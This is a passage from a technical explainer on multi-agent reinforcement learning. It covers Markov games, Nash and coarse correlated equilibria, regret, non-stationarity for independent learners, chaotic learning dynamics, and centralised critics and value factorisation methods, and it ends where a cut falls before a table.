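# Multi-agent reinforcement learning: interdependent rewards, non-stationarity and exploration

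## What changes when several agents learn at once

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains two or more agents together in one environment. The agents might be warehouse robots on one floor, two poker players, cars on the same road, or several copies of a language model working on one task. Each agent's reward depends on what the others do, and their behavior keeps changing because they are learning too. Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that most of reinforcement learning's famous successes, including Go and poker, involve more than one agent. However, much of the theory behind the training methods assumes a single agent.

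### One agent learning alone

A single agent trains in a loop. The agent observes the state of the environment, such as the position of the pieces on a board, and takes an action. The environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, which is a single number. A learning algorithm uses that reward to adjust the agent's policy, which is its rule for choosing actions. The policy usually assigns a probability to each action in each state. An episode is one run of the loop from a starting state to an end.

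The agent seeks a high return over the whole episode, since an action that brings a reward now may lead to a state where later rewards are low. The return is $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, with probabilities that never change.

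*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) uses a three-cell corridor as a minimal example. A step to the right succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent in place. Entering the rightmost cell gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. For a step right from the middle cell, $Q = 0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.9 \times Q$, so $Q$ is 0.976. From the leftmost cell, one step further from the reward, it is 0.857.

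An agent in training does not have the number 0.8 and has to estimate Q-values from experience. Q-learning, the classic method, makes one small correction after every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right)$$

The target, in brackets, is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the action with the highest estimate in the next state $s'$. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves towards it. Suppose all estimates start at 0 and $\alpha$ is 0.5. A successful step right from the middle cell lifts its estimate to 0.5. If the next attempt slips, the target is $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$ and the estimate falls to 0.475. Another success takes it to 0.7375. This method has been proved to converge to the true values of the best policy if the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace, the agent keeps trying every action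 in every state, and the environment's probabilities stay fixed.

Policy-gradient methods skip the table of values and adjust the policy itself, typically a neural network with parameters $\theta$. They climb the slope of the expected return $J$:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left(Q(s,a)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right)$$

Each update makes actions that led to high returns more likely and the rest less likely. Many versions train a second network, the critic, to estimate the values in this formula. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the most widely used member of the family, takes several gradient steps on each batch of experience but removes any incentive to move an action's probability more than a set amount, typically 20%, from its old value. This keeps the new policy close to the one that gathered the data, which matters because data from one policy is a poor guide to a very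 different one.

Whichever method it uses, an agent that gathers its own data faces a trade-off. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, describe exploration as acquiring new information about the environment and exploitation as using current knowledge to earn more. Three common rules strike the balance:

- Epsilon-greedy takes a random action with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and the best-looking action otherwise.
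- Softmax picks each action with probability proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a)/\tau)$, where $\tau$ is the temperature. With two actions valued at 1 and 0, the better one comes up 73% of the time at $\tau = 1$ and almost always at $\tau = 0.1$.
- An optimism bonus adds to each estimate a term that shrinks as the agent tries the action more often, such as $c\sqrt{\ln t / n}$ after $n$ tries in $t$ rounds, and the agent takes the action with the highest total.

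All three assume that information stays true once gathered, so an agent can give up some reward to explore early, then use the results later. When other agents are also learning, it can no longer rely on that assumption.

### Several agents in one environment

The standard model for several agents is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game:

$$G = (\mathcal{N}, \mathcal{S}, \{\mathcal{A}_i\}, \mathcal{T}, \{\mathcal{R}_i\}, \gamma)$$

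Here $\mathcal{N}$ is the set of agents, $\mathcal{S}$ the set of states and $\mathcal{A}_i$ the set of actions open to agent $i$. At each step all agents observe the state and act at the same moment, which produces a joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$. The function $\mathcal{T}(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability of each next state, and $\mathcal{R}_i(s, a, s')$ gives agent $i$'s reward. Both depend on the joint action. If $\pi$ stands for everyone's policies together, agent $i$'s expected return from state $s$ is

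$$V_i^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left(\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \mathcal{R}_i(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right)$$

With one agent, the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process. Garrido-Merchán attributes everything hard about the multi-agent case to replacing the single action with a list of actions and the single reward with a list of rewards. Each agent then has its own value function, which depends on all the agents' policies. Unless the rewards are identical, training has no single quantity to maximize.

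In many tasks no agent sees the whole state. A robot sees only what its own camera shows, and a card player sees only one hand. The model then includes a set of possible observations $\mathcal{O}_i$ for each agent and a function $\mathcal{Z}(o \mid s', a)$, which gives the probability that the agents receive observations $o = (o_1, \dots, o_n)$ after joint action $a$ leads to state $s'$. Each agent's policy can depend only on that agent's own history of observations and actions. When all agents also share one reward, the model is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, which is the usual model of a team whose members act on separate information.

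Partial observation is a bigger problem for a team than for a lone agent. A lone agent can compress its history into a belief, meaning a probability for each possible state, and still act just as well. A team member also has to predict its teammates' actions, which depend on observations it never receives.

Garrido-Merchán gives an example in which a victim is behind one of two doors, and each of two rescuers gets a private signal that points to the correct door 80% of the time. The pair scores 10 if both enter the correct door, −10 if both enter the empty one, and a penalty if they split up. A controller with access to both signals could average 6.0. If the penalty for splitting up is −20, rescuers who follow their signals average −0.4, and they do better to ignore the signals and always enter the same agreed door, which averages 0. If the penalty is only −2, following the signals averages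 5.36. The signals are equally accurate in both versions, so the penalty for splitting up determines whether the rescuers should use them. A trained team that ignores its observations may therefore be behaving correctly.

### Three small games

A Markov game with one state and one step is a table of payoffs, and three such tables are enough to show most of what goes wrong when several agents learn at once. In each table, one agent picks the row and the other picks the column. The row agent's payoff is listed first in each cell.

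In a coordination game the agents share every reward. This one is a three-action game of Garrido-Merchán's with one action removed:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 0 | 4, 4 |

In matching pennies the interests are exactly opposed. The row agent wins if the coins match, the column agent if they differ:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

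In the prisoner's dilemma the interests are mixed. Both agents do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains by defecting:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the coordination game, the table alone doesn't determine the row agent's best action, which is A if its partner plays A and B if its partner plays B. The same is true in matching pennies, where the row agent does best by matching the other agent's choice. The row agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem with a definite answer only when the other agent's behaviour is fixed. The prisoner's dilemma is an exception, since defecting gives a higher reward whatever the other agent does (5 rather than 3 if the other cooperates, 1 rather than 0 if it defects). Even there, the size of the reward for defecting depends on the other agent's action.

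Each state in a larger Markov game also has a payoff table like these. Each entry is the immediate reward for a joint action plus the discounted value of what follows. Single-agent Q-learning uses the maximum over actions, but no single rule replaces that maximum in all multi-agent games. In the coordination game, the largest entry, 10, is the right value to carry back to earlier states if the agents manage to coordinate on it. In matching pennies, the row agent's largest entry is 1, but the state is worth 0 against a competent opponent. In the prisoner's dilemma, the possible values are 5, 3 and 1, and choosing among them requires a prediction about the other agent.

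### Best responses, equilibria and regret

A best response is the policy that earns an agent the most while the others' policies stay fixed. In symbols, agent $i$'s best responses to the policies $\pi_{-i}$ of everyone else are

$$\mathrm{BR}_i(\pi_{-i}) = \arg\max_{\pi_i} u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$$

where $u_i$ is the agent's expected payoff. Suppose the partner in the coordination game plays A with probability $q$. Then A earns $10q$ on average and B earns $4(1-q)$, so A is the best response whenever $q$ exceeds 2/7. In matching pennies the row agent should play Heads if the opponent does so more than half the time. In the prisoner's dilemma the best response is always to defect.

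A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which each is a best response to the others, so no agent gains by changing its policy alone. The only equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection. Matching pennies has no equilibrium in which the agents choose fixed actions, because in every cell of the table one of the two would gain by switching. In its only equilibrium, each agent chooses between its two actions at random with equal probability, and the average payoff is 0.

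The coordination game has three equilibria: both agents play A, both play B, or each plays A with probability 2/7. In the third, they often choose different actions and earn 2.86 on average. A team whose training has converged to a Nash equilibrium may therefore earn 10, 4 or 2.86.

An outcome is Pareto-better than another if at least one agent gains and none loses. Both playing A is Pareto-better than both playing B, and mutual cooperation is Pareto-better than mutual defection. The two cases need different remedies. A team stuck at B has settled on the wrong convention, and once both agents play A, neither has a reason to switch. Two cooperating prisoners can each gain 2 by defecting, so better coordination alone will not keep them cooperating. In matching pennies, no outcome is Pareto-better than any other, because whatever one agent gains the other loses.

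Nash equilibria are also hard to compute once interests are mixed. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) is one of many works that settle for a weaker goal for this reason, the coarse correlated equilibrium. Imagine a device that draws a joint action from some distribution $\sigma$ and hands each agent its part. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no agent would gain by ignoring the device and committing in advance to one fixed action $a_i'$:

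$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \sigma}\, u_i(a_i', a_{-i}) \le \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \sigma}\, u_i(a) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and action } a_i'$$

In the coordination game, a shared coin flip that sends both agents to A or both to B averages 7. An agent that ignored the coin would average 5 by always playing A and 2 by always playing B, so each agent does better by following it. No pair of independent policies can produce this pattern, because the agents' choices are correlated.

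Garrido-Merchán uses rock-paper-scissors to show that the condition is weak. If the device picks one of the three throws at random and gives it to both agents, every round is a tie. Neither agent could average more than 0 by always playing the same throw, so the pattern meets the condition. Yet an agent that played Paper whenever the device told it to play Rock would win all of those rounds.

Weak or not, this is the kind of equilibrium that learning tends to reach, and the link is regret. For a single agent, regret compares the learner's total reward with that of the optimal policy. With several agents no policy is optimal in general, so the comparison is with the best single action in hindsight, given what the others actually played over $T$ rounds:

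$$\mathrm{Reg}_i(T) = \max_{a_i'} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(u_i(a_i', a_{-i}^t) - u_i(a^t)\right)$$

Suppose the column agent in matching pennies shows Heads in seven of ten rounds, and the row agent matches the column agent's choice in five, for a total payoff of 0. Always playing Heads would have earned 7 − 3 = 4, so the row agent's regret is 4. If every agent's average regret per round shrinks to zero, the record of joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since the equilibrium condition amounts to zero average regret for everyone.

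Low regret does not necessarily mean that agents do well. If two agents cooperate for 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, each has a regret of 200, because it could have earned 5 a round instead of 3 by defecting while the other cooperated. If both always defect, they have no regret, even though both would earn more by cooperating. Regret is calculated with the other agent's moves held fixed, so it does not account for any retaliation that a change of behaviour would have provoked.

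### Four difficulties for training

The first difficulty is that each agent's environment changes as the other agents learn. The convergence proof for Q-learning assumes that the probabilities of an action's results in a given state are fixed, but those probabilities depend partly on what the other agents do. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors, where Paper is the right response to an opponent that always plays Rock, but only until that opponent updates its policy. In matching pennies, two learners that always take the action that looks best can cycle through the four combinations of actions for as long as training lasts. Their average reward may stay flat throughout, which is easy to mistake for convergence.

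Exploration becomes misleading for a related reason. An agent judges its actions by the rewards they earned, which depend on what its partners were trying at the time. Suppose the partner in the coordination game is still experimenting and plays A only a fifth of the time. Action A then averages 2 and action B averages 3.2. The learner shifts towards B, which makes A look worse to the partner, and the pair can settle on a reward of 4 when 10 was available, even though both agents calculated their averages correctly.

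Credit assignment means working out how much each agent or action contributed to a reward. Even a single agent faces this problem over time, as when a chess program wins and has to work out which of its moves deserve the credit. When several agents share a reward, they also have to work out which agent deserves it. Maisonhaute and colleagues describe two agents that collect resources for a common score. One walks away from a resource just as the other picks one up, so the score rises and training reinforces the first agent's walking away.

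Even with full information, "contribution" has more than one reasonable meaning. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, three agents clear 36 pallets together, while the first two alone would clear 26. Measured by what the team would lose without it, the third agent contributed 10. By the same measure, each of the other two contributed 20, so the three contributions add up to 50, more than the 36 pallets they cleared. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages each agent's added contribution over every order in which the team could have assembled. It gives 14.67, 14.67 and 6.67, which add up to 36 apart from rounding. Its drawback is the amount of computation, because the number of sub-teams to evaluate doubles with each extra agent.

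The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each agent has ten actions, two agents have a hundred joint actions and six have a million. This growth hinders the most direct way of handling non-stationarity, which is to have each agent's value estimates account for what all the others are doing. Zhang and colleagues note that an agent may need to reason over the whole joint action space to cope with changing partners, and a table of every combination soon becomes too large to fill.

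## Independent learners and the moving target

The simplest way to train several agents is to give each one its own single-agent algorithm, such as Q-learning or PPO, and run them all at once. Each of these independent learners adjusts its policy using its own observations and rewards, and treats the other agents as part of the environment. The agents exchange no information, so another can be added without modifying the rest of the setup.

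The usual reference for this approach is *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: Independent vs. Cooperative Agents* (Tan, 1993), in which Tan trained hunters to chase randomly moving prey around a grid. In one version of the task, two hunters had to close in on the same prey to catch it. Each independent hunter learned to head straight for a prey, which worked when both picked the same one but earned a penalty when they did not. Their performance kept fluctuating during training. The problem, Tan wrote, was that the hunters "ignore each other". Hunters that could also sense their partner's position had more states to learn about and started more slowly, but they soon overtook the independent ones.

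### The environment one agent faces

An independent learner tries to estimate the results of its own action $a_i$. In a Markov game those results also depend on the other agents' actions $a_{-i}$, which the algorithm leaves out, so it ends up measuring an average over them. Let $\pi_{-i}^k$ be the other agents' policies after $k$ training updates. Agent $i$ then faces these transition probabilities:

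$$P_i^k(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}^k(a_{-i} \mid s)\, \mathcal{T}(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i})$$

Its expected reward is the same kind of average:

$$R_i^k(s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}^k(a_{-i} \mid s) \sum_{s'} \mathcal{T}(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i})\, \mathcal{R}_i(s, a_i, a_{-i}, s')$$

The rules of the game, $\mathcal{T}$ and $\mathcal{R}_i$, stay the same, but the weights $\pi_{-i}^k$ change whenever another agent updates its policy. If the others stop learning, agent $i$ has an ordinary Markov decision process. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) notes that single-agent algorithms are then enough, even if the others choose their actions at random.

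Suppose a second robot joins the first in the three-cell corridor from the previous section. A step right from the middle cell still succeeds 80% of the time when the second robot keeps clear, but only 20% of the time when it blocks the way. If it blocks a quarter of the time, the first robot's step succeeds with probability $0.75 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0.2 = 0.65$, and the Q-value of the step is 0.949. If the second robot then learns to block three quarters of the time, the probability falls to 0.35 and the Q-value to 0.843. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out more generally in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that an agent's expected return can change while its own policy stays the same.

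The first robot's chance of success changed by 0.3, which is the change in the second robot's behaviour (0.5) times the difference that robot's action makes (0.6). In general, any transition probability that agent $i$ faces can change by at most the total shift in the other agents' policies times the largest difference their actions can make to that probability.

Even a modest shift undermines the convergence proof for Q-learning. The proof requires the learning rate to shrink over time so that random noise averages out, but this works only if all the samples come from the same environment. Suppose the first robot estimates its chance of success by averaging all its attempts, and the second robot changes its behaviour after 1,000 of them. After another 1,000 attempts, the estimate is about 0.5, which was never the correct value. A constant learning rate would discard the old data sooner,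 but the estimate would then keep fluctuating even if the second robot settled down.

A single agent can also face a changing environment. A delivery robot's wheels wear down, and traffic is different in winter. Those changes would happen whatever the robot did, so it can track them by giving old data less weight. But other learners change in response to what the agent does. In *The world of Independent learners is not Markovian*, Laurent and colleagues (2011) worked out formal conditions under which this feedback breaks the Markov property, meaning that the current state no longer contains everything needed to predict what comes next. Two training runs can reach the same state after different histories. If the other agents learned different things along the way, the same action will have different results in the two runs.

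### From spirals to chaos

Matching pennies shows what this feedback can do even when nothing is random and both agents know their gradients exactly. Let the row agent play Heads with probability $\tfrac12 + x$ and the column agent with probability $\tfrac12 + y$, so that $x$ and $y$ measure the distance from equilibrium. The row agent's expected payoff is $4xy$ and the column agent's is $-4xy$. If both take a gradient step of size $\eta$ at the same moment, the result is

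$$x' = x + 4\eta y, \qquad y' = y - 4\eta x$$

Squaring and adding gives

$$x'^2 + y'^2 = (1 + 16\eta^2)(x^2 + y^2)$$

Every step therefore takes the pair further from equilibrium. At $\eta = 0.05$ the squared distance grows by 4% a step, so the distance doubles in about 35 steps. If the row agent starts at 60% Heads and the column agent at 50%, the policies spiral outwards until, on the 86th step, the column agent plays Heads every time. By then the row agent is moving towards Heads to match it, which gives the column agent a reason to switch to Tails.

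A smaller step size slows the spiral without reversing it. The agents' distance from the equilibrium grows by 87% per loop at $\eta = 0.05$ and by about 6% at $\eta = 0.005$. With infinitely small steps, the two agents would circle the equilibrium at a constant distance. One remedy is to average the policies over time, which the section on training against opponents covers.

With three actions the paths can become much less regular. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, studied rock-paper-scissors in the limit of infinitely small steps. In their model each player raises the probability of a throw in proportion to how often it already uses the throw and how far the throw beats the player's average payoff:

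$$\dot{x}_i = x_i\left((Ay)_i - x^\top A y\right)$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the two players' policies and $A$ is the first player's payoff table. When ties are worth 0, as in the ordinary game, the policies follow regular orbits around the equilibrium. The researchers then made ties worth 0.25 to one player and −0.25 to the other, which kept the game zero-sum. Their example is two broadcasters competing for one time slot, where one company's programmes are better whenever both show the same kind.

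That small change was enough to produce chaos, in which tiny differences in the starting policies grow exponentially. Sato and colleagues published growth rates for five starting points. Three were chaotic when ties were worth 0.25, and four when ties were worth 0.5. In the most chaotic case at 0.25, the growth rate was 0.049, so the gap between two almost identical starting points would double about every 14 time units in the model. The chaotic paths run so close to regular ones that nobody could predict which kind a given starting point would produce.

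Players in this model earn the equilibrium payoff on average over time, whichever path their learning follows. However, someone who stops training at an arbitrary moment gets the current policy, which may be easy to beat.

Chaos also becomes more common in games with more players. In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) generated games with random payoffs and a large number of actions, and worked out which settings of the learning rule led to a stable outcome. The range of such settings shrank to zero as the number of players grew. Real tasks don't have random payoffs, so this is better evidence about games without helpful structure than about any particular application.

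### One learner against two in a network

A cleaner way to measure the effect is to train one agent, add a second learner and see what happens to the first. *Analysis of Independent Learning in Network Agents* (Tayeen, Biswal and colleagues, 2022) did this in a simulated network of 11 routers and 18 links, with one user requesting data from one source. Each learning router ran its own deep Q-learning algorithm to choose which of two neighbours to forward requests to. Its reward was the negative of the average round-trip time, minus four seconds for every packet it had to resend.

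In the first run, only one router learned. In the second, one of the two neighbours it could forward to also learned. The first router's total reward per episode was lower and fluctuated more in the second run. Tayeen and colleagues attribute this to non-stationarity, as each router kept changing its choice in reaction to the other.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. In the first run, every non-learning router forwarded along the best path. In the second, the neighbour was trying out bad routes as part of its training, which would have lowered the first router's reward even if the first router had learned perfectly. A better control would have been a neighbour that made the same number of bad choices under a fixed policy.

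The team compared four learning routers with a standard rule that uses the path with the shortest delay and switches only when that path fails. The standard rule delivered 10% to 36% more data across the five request rates tested. The best path from one of the routers had a theoretical round trip of 49.51 milliseconds, yet more than half of the delays measured in training were above 300 milliseconds. Other learners were only part of the problem, because rewards also arrived late and no router could see whether its two options led to the same congested link. Training lasted only 50 simulated minutes, and the reported learning rate of 1.0 is far higher than is usual for neural networks.

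### Could a better learning rule fix this?

*Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) showed that the problem extends beyond gradient ascent. A learning rule is uncoupled if each agent's adjustments do not depend on the other agents' payoffs. Independent Q-learning and PPO are both uncoupled because each agent learns from its own rewards. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no uncoupled rule can guarantee convergence to a Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium.

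Matching pennies illustrates why. Suppose the row agent plays Heads 70% of the time and the column agent 50%. To reach the equilibrium, the row agent must return to 50%. Now suppose only the column agent's payoffs change, so that it earns 7 for showing Heads against Tails, 3 for showing Tails against Heads, and nothing when the coins match. The equilibrium is now 70% for the row agent and 50% for the column agent, so the row agent should stay where it is. The row agent's own payoffs are identical in the two games, so an uncoupled rule must make the same adjustment in both. If it keeps the row agent at 70% in the second game, it also keeps it there in the first, where the agent should return to 50%. The gradient rule behaves this way because the change in $x$ depends on $y$ alone.

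The theorem applies to deterministic rules that respond only to the agents' current policies. *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2006), by the same two researchers, showed that random experimentation combined with some memory can succeed. If a game has an equilibrium in fixed actions, remembering the last two rounds is enough. An agent repeats its action if no agent changed its action between those rounds and its own action was a best response. Otherwise, it picks at random. Once all the agents play such an equilibrium twice in a row, none of them changes its action again.

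This is closer to blind search than to learning. If six agents each choose at random from ten actions and the game has a single equilibrium, they have a one-in-a-million chance of playing it in any given round. They have to play it twice in a row, which would take on the order of a trillion rounds.

*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis et al., 2022) drops the restriction to uncoupled rules. It proves that in some games no learning process, even one with full knowledge of every player's payoffs, has exactly the game's Nash equilibria as its set of long-run outcomes.

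The theorem is weaker than it sounds. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) points to a trivial process that reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game from every starting point. It picks one equilibrium in advance and goes straight to it. In the coordination game, such a process could always go to both agents playing A. It would then move away from both playing B, even though that is also an equilibrium. Its resting points are therefore only some of the equilibria, so it doesn't contradict the theorem. The games used in the proof are also degenerate, meaning that they have tied payoffs and a small change would break the ties.

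For someone training agents, the practical obstacle is therefore finding an equilibrium. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* argues that research should return to this problem. Computing a Nash equilibrium in a general game is PPAD-hard, which is strong evidence that no method, including any learning rule, is fast in every game. Neither impossibility theorem affects coarse correlated equilibria, which the agents' average play approaches if each agent keeps its own regret low.

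### Why independent learning often works anyway

These results concern guarantees across every possible game, and a particular task may be much easier. Independent PPO, for instance, does well on several cooperative benchmarks, as the next section describes. The limit derived from the corridor example suggests this could be because an agent's environment changes little when the other agents update slowly or when their actions have little effect on it.

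PPO discourages large changes to a policy in any one update, which protects the agent's own training and gives its partners a steadier target. This helps less in larger groups, because small changes by many agents add up.

Tan's hunters illustrate the second. When each hunter could catch prey alone, hunters that shared their policies or experience learned faster, but the independent ones eventually did just as well. Hunters that shared what they saw kept a lasting lead if their field of view was large enough, because each knew more about where the prey was. When a catch required two hunters, the independent ones never did as well as hunters that could sense their partners. *Scalable and Independent Learning of Nash Equilibrium Policies in n-Player Stochastic Games* (2023) describes the general task as hopeless and studies a class of games with weak coupling of this kind. Each agent's own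 state depends only on its own actions, so the other agents can change its rewards but not its transition probabilities.

Shared interests help for a different reason. In the coordination game from the previous section, both agents climb the gradient of the same reward, so a small simultaneous step normally raises it. Each agent's gradient is $14q - 4$, where $q$ is the partner's probability of playing A. If both start at 50% and use the same step size as in matching pennies, their probabilities of playing A rise to 65%, then 90.5%, then 100%. The agents don't spiral, but they can still settle on the wrong action, and if both start at 20%, they reach B just as quickly.

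*Scalable and Independent Learning* lists similar guarantees for Markov potential games, where a single function tracks what every agent gains by changing its own policy. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang, 2021) presents simple independent learning rules that do converge in zero-sum Markov games, where the agents' interests are exactly opposed.

Shared interests are not enough if the agents learn too fast, however. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, studied a large population choosing between two options, such as two roads, that become more costly as more people use them. If everyone learns at the same speed, their model updates the share $x$ on the first road as follows:

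$$x' = \frac{x}{x + (1-x)\,e^{a(x-b)}}$$

The two roads have equal costs when a share $b$ of drivers takes the first road, and $a$ grows with the learning rate. Suppose $b$ is 60% and 65% of drivers are on the first road. With $a = 4$, the share goes to 60.3% and then to 60.0%. With $a = 20$, it goes to 41%, then 97%, then 2%, because everyone reacts to the same congestion at once. Bielawski and colleagues proved that fast enough learning leads to chaos whenever the two roads have different cost functions. The average share on each road still matches the equilibrium, but the average driver's cost is higher than at equilibrium, whereas the chaos in rock-paper-scissors did not lower the players' average payoff.

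Slow updates and a shared reward can also produce agents that succeed only with the partners they trained with. In a case study, *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) found that agents trained together learned brittle conventions, which failed when their partners did not adapt to them. When the task required it, the same models learned policies based on their observations. The paper therefore attributes the brittle conventions to the design of the benchmarks, which let agents score well by adapting to each other.

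## Stabilising a team by training it together

Independent learners ignore information that is usually available during training. Most training takes place in a simulator or a laboratory, where one program can record every agent's observations and actions as well as the full state of the environment. Centralised training with decentralised execution uses this information to improve the agents' policies. Each finished policy depends only on its own agent's observations, so two warehouse robots trained this way can work without a radio link between them.

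Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, places the approach between two extremes. At one extreme, a single controller chooses every agent's action from everyone's observations. This requires constant communication, and the number of joint actions grows exponentially with team size. At the other, each agent trains separately, which is the only option when there is no training phase before the agents start work. Amato notes that nobody has formally defined the approach, and he includes any method that uses information in training that the agents will lack afterwards.

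### A critic that takes every agent's action as input

A policy-gradient method no longer needs its critic once training ends, so the critic can take inputs that the agents will never have. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, built their algorithm, MADDPG, on this idea. Each agent's critic receives the actions of all the agents, plus their observations or the state. The argument for it fits on one line:

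$$P(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_n, \pi_1, \dots, \pi_n) = P(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_n)$$

Once all the agents' actions are given, their policies have no further effect on the next state. In the corridor example from the previous section, an independent learner's probability of a successful step fell from 0.65 to 0.35 when the second robot began to block more often. A critic that also takes the second robot's action as input has to learn two success probabilities, 0.8 when the way is clear and 0.2 when it is blocked, and these stay the same however often the second robot blocks.

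A joint critic's target is steadier than an independent learner's, but it still changes when the other agents change their behaviour. *A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) concludes that each agent's critic "deals with a stationary environment", which is true only of a single step. A value also covers the steps that follow, and those depend on what the other agents will do. When the second robot goes from blocking a quarter of the time to three quarters, the joint critic's value for a step right falls from 0.971 to 0.952 if the way is clear, and from 0.883 to 0.807 if it is blocked. The independent learner's single estimate falls further, from 0.949 to 0.843.

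MADDPG trains a separate critic for each agent, so it also works when the agents' rewards differ or conflict. To compute its targets, each critic needs the other agents' current policies. These are available in a simulator, and Lowe and colleagues also describe how an agent can learn to approximate them from the actions it observes. According to *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), MADDPG is no longer widely used because newer methods often do better, but many of these keep the centralised critic.

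### Why the critic alone does not produce coordination

It seems natural that a critic with everyone's actions would help agents coordinate. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proved that on average it doesn't. Let $h_i$ be agent $i$'s own history of observations and actions, and $h$ the histories of the whole team. The value that a separate critic learns is an average of the values that a centralised critic learns:

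$$Q_i(h_i, a_i) = \mathbb{E}\left(Q(h, a) \mid h_i, a_i\right)$$

A separate critic averages over the other agents' observations and actions while it learns. With a centralised critic, this averaging happens later, when agent $i$ updates its policy on many samples in which those observations and actions vary. If both critics are accurate, they give the same expected policy gradient.

In the earlier coordination game, the centralised critic correctly assigns a value of 10 to both agents playing A. But if the partner plays A only a fifth of the time, the value of A in the agent's updates averages 2, against 3.2 for B, so the agent drifts towards B just as an independent learner does.

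The centralised critic also makes the updates noisier. Its value for A is 10 in some samples and 0 in others, with a variance of 16, while an accurate separate critic gives 2 every time. Lyu and colleagues proved that the variance of the gradient is never lower with a centralised critic than with separate ones. They also ran each method 50 times on the climbing game, a harsher coordination problem that the next section covers. Agents trained with either kind of critic settled on a poor joint action, while a single controller for both agents always found the best one.

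Centralisation can help because real critics are not perfectly accurate. A centralised critic doesn't have to average over a partner's varying actions, so it is easier to train and adapts faster when policies change. On most of the benchmarks in the study, this gain roughly offset the extra noise, and the two kinds of critic performed alike. The exceptions included a pursuit task where the centralised version fell behind when the grid grew from 6 × 6 to 12 × 12. In another task, two agents could listen for a tiger before opening one of two doors. Agents with a centralised critic stopped listening and opened an agreed door at once.

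Many implementations give the critic the true state instead of the agents' histories, which can bias the gradient. If the critic's input already includes the tiger's location, its estimates give little credit for actions that reveal it, although the agents need that information. Lyu and colleagues recommend giving the critic both the histories and the state, which removes the bias. In theory this critic has the noisiest gradient, but it usually did best on the harder tasks.

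### Splitting the team's value between agents

Q-learning needs a different approach, because its value estimates are also what the agents use to choose actions. Value factorisation learns one value for the team and builds it from parts that each agent can compute alone. The simplest version, value decomposition networks or VDN, adds the parts up:

$$Q(h, a) \approx \sum_i Q_i(h_i, a_i)$$

Training compares the sum of the agents' $Q_i$ with the team's reward plus the discounted value of the next step, and adjusts every agent's network to reduce the difference. After training, each agent takes the action with its highest $Q_i$. Because the total is a sum, these separate choices also maximise the total. Six agents with ten actions each have 60 values to compare, whereas a table of joint actions would have a million. Training fits only the sum, so the individual $Q_i$ are not forecasts of any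 agent's return.

QMIX replaces the sum with a small neural network that mixes the agents' values into a total, $Q_{\text{tot}}$. The weights of this network can depend on the full state, so an agent's part may count for more in some situations than in others. They cannot be negative, which guarantees that

$$\frac{\partial Q_{\text{tot}}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i$$

Raising one agent's value therefore never lowers the total, and separate choices still maximise it. The mixing network is needed only in training.

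The price is that an agent's ranking of its actions cannot depend on what its teammates do at the same moment. The coordination game already breaks this condition. A is better than B if the partner plays A, and worse if the partner plays B, so no mixing network with non-negative weights can reproduce its four payoffs. What the agents learn then depends on which joint actions they happened to try. These are the closest fits, by squared error, for two sets of training data:

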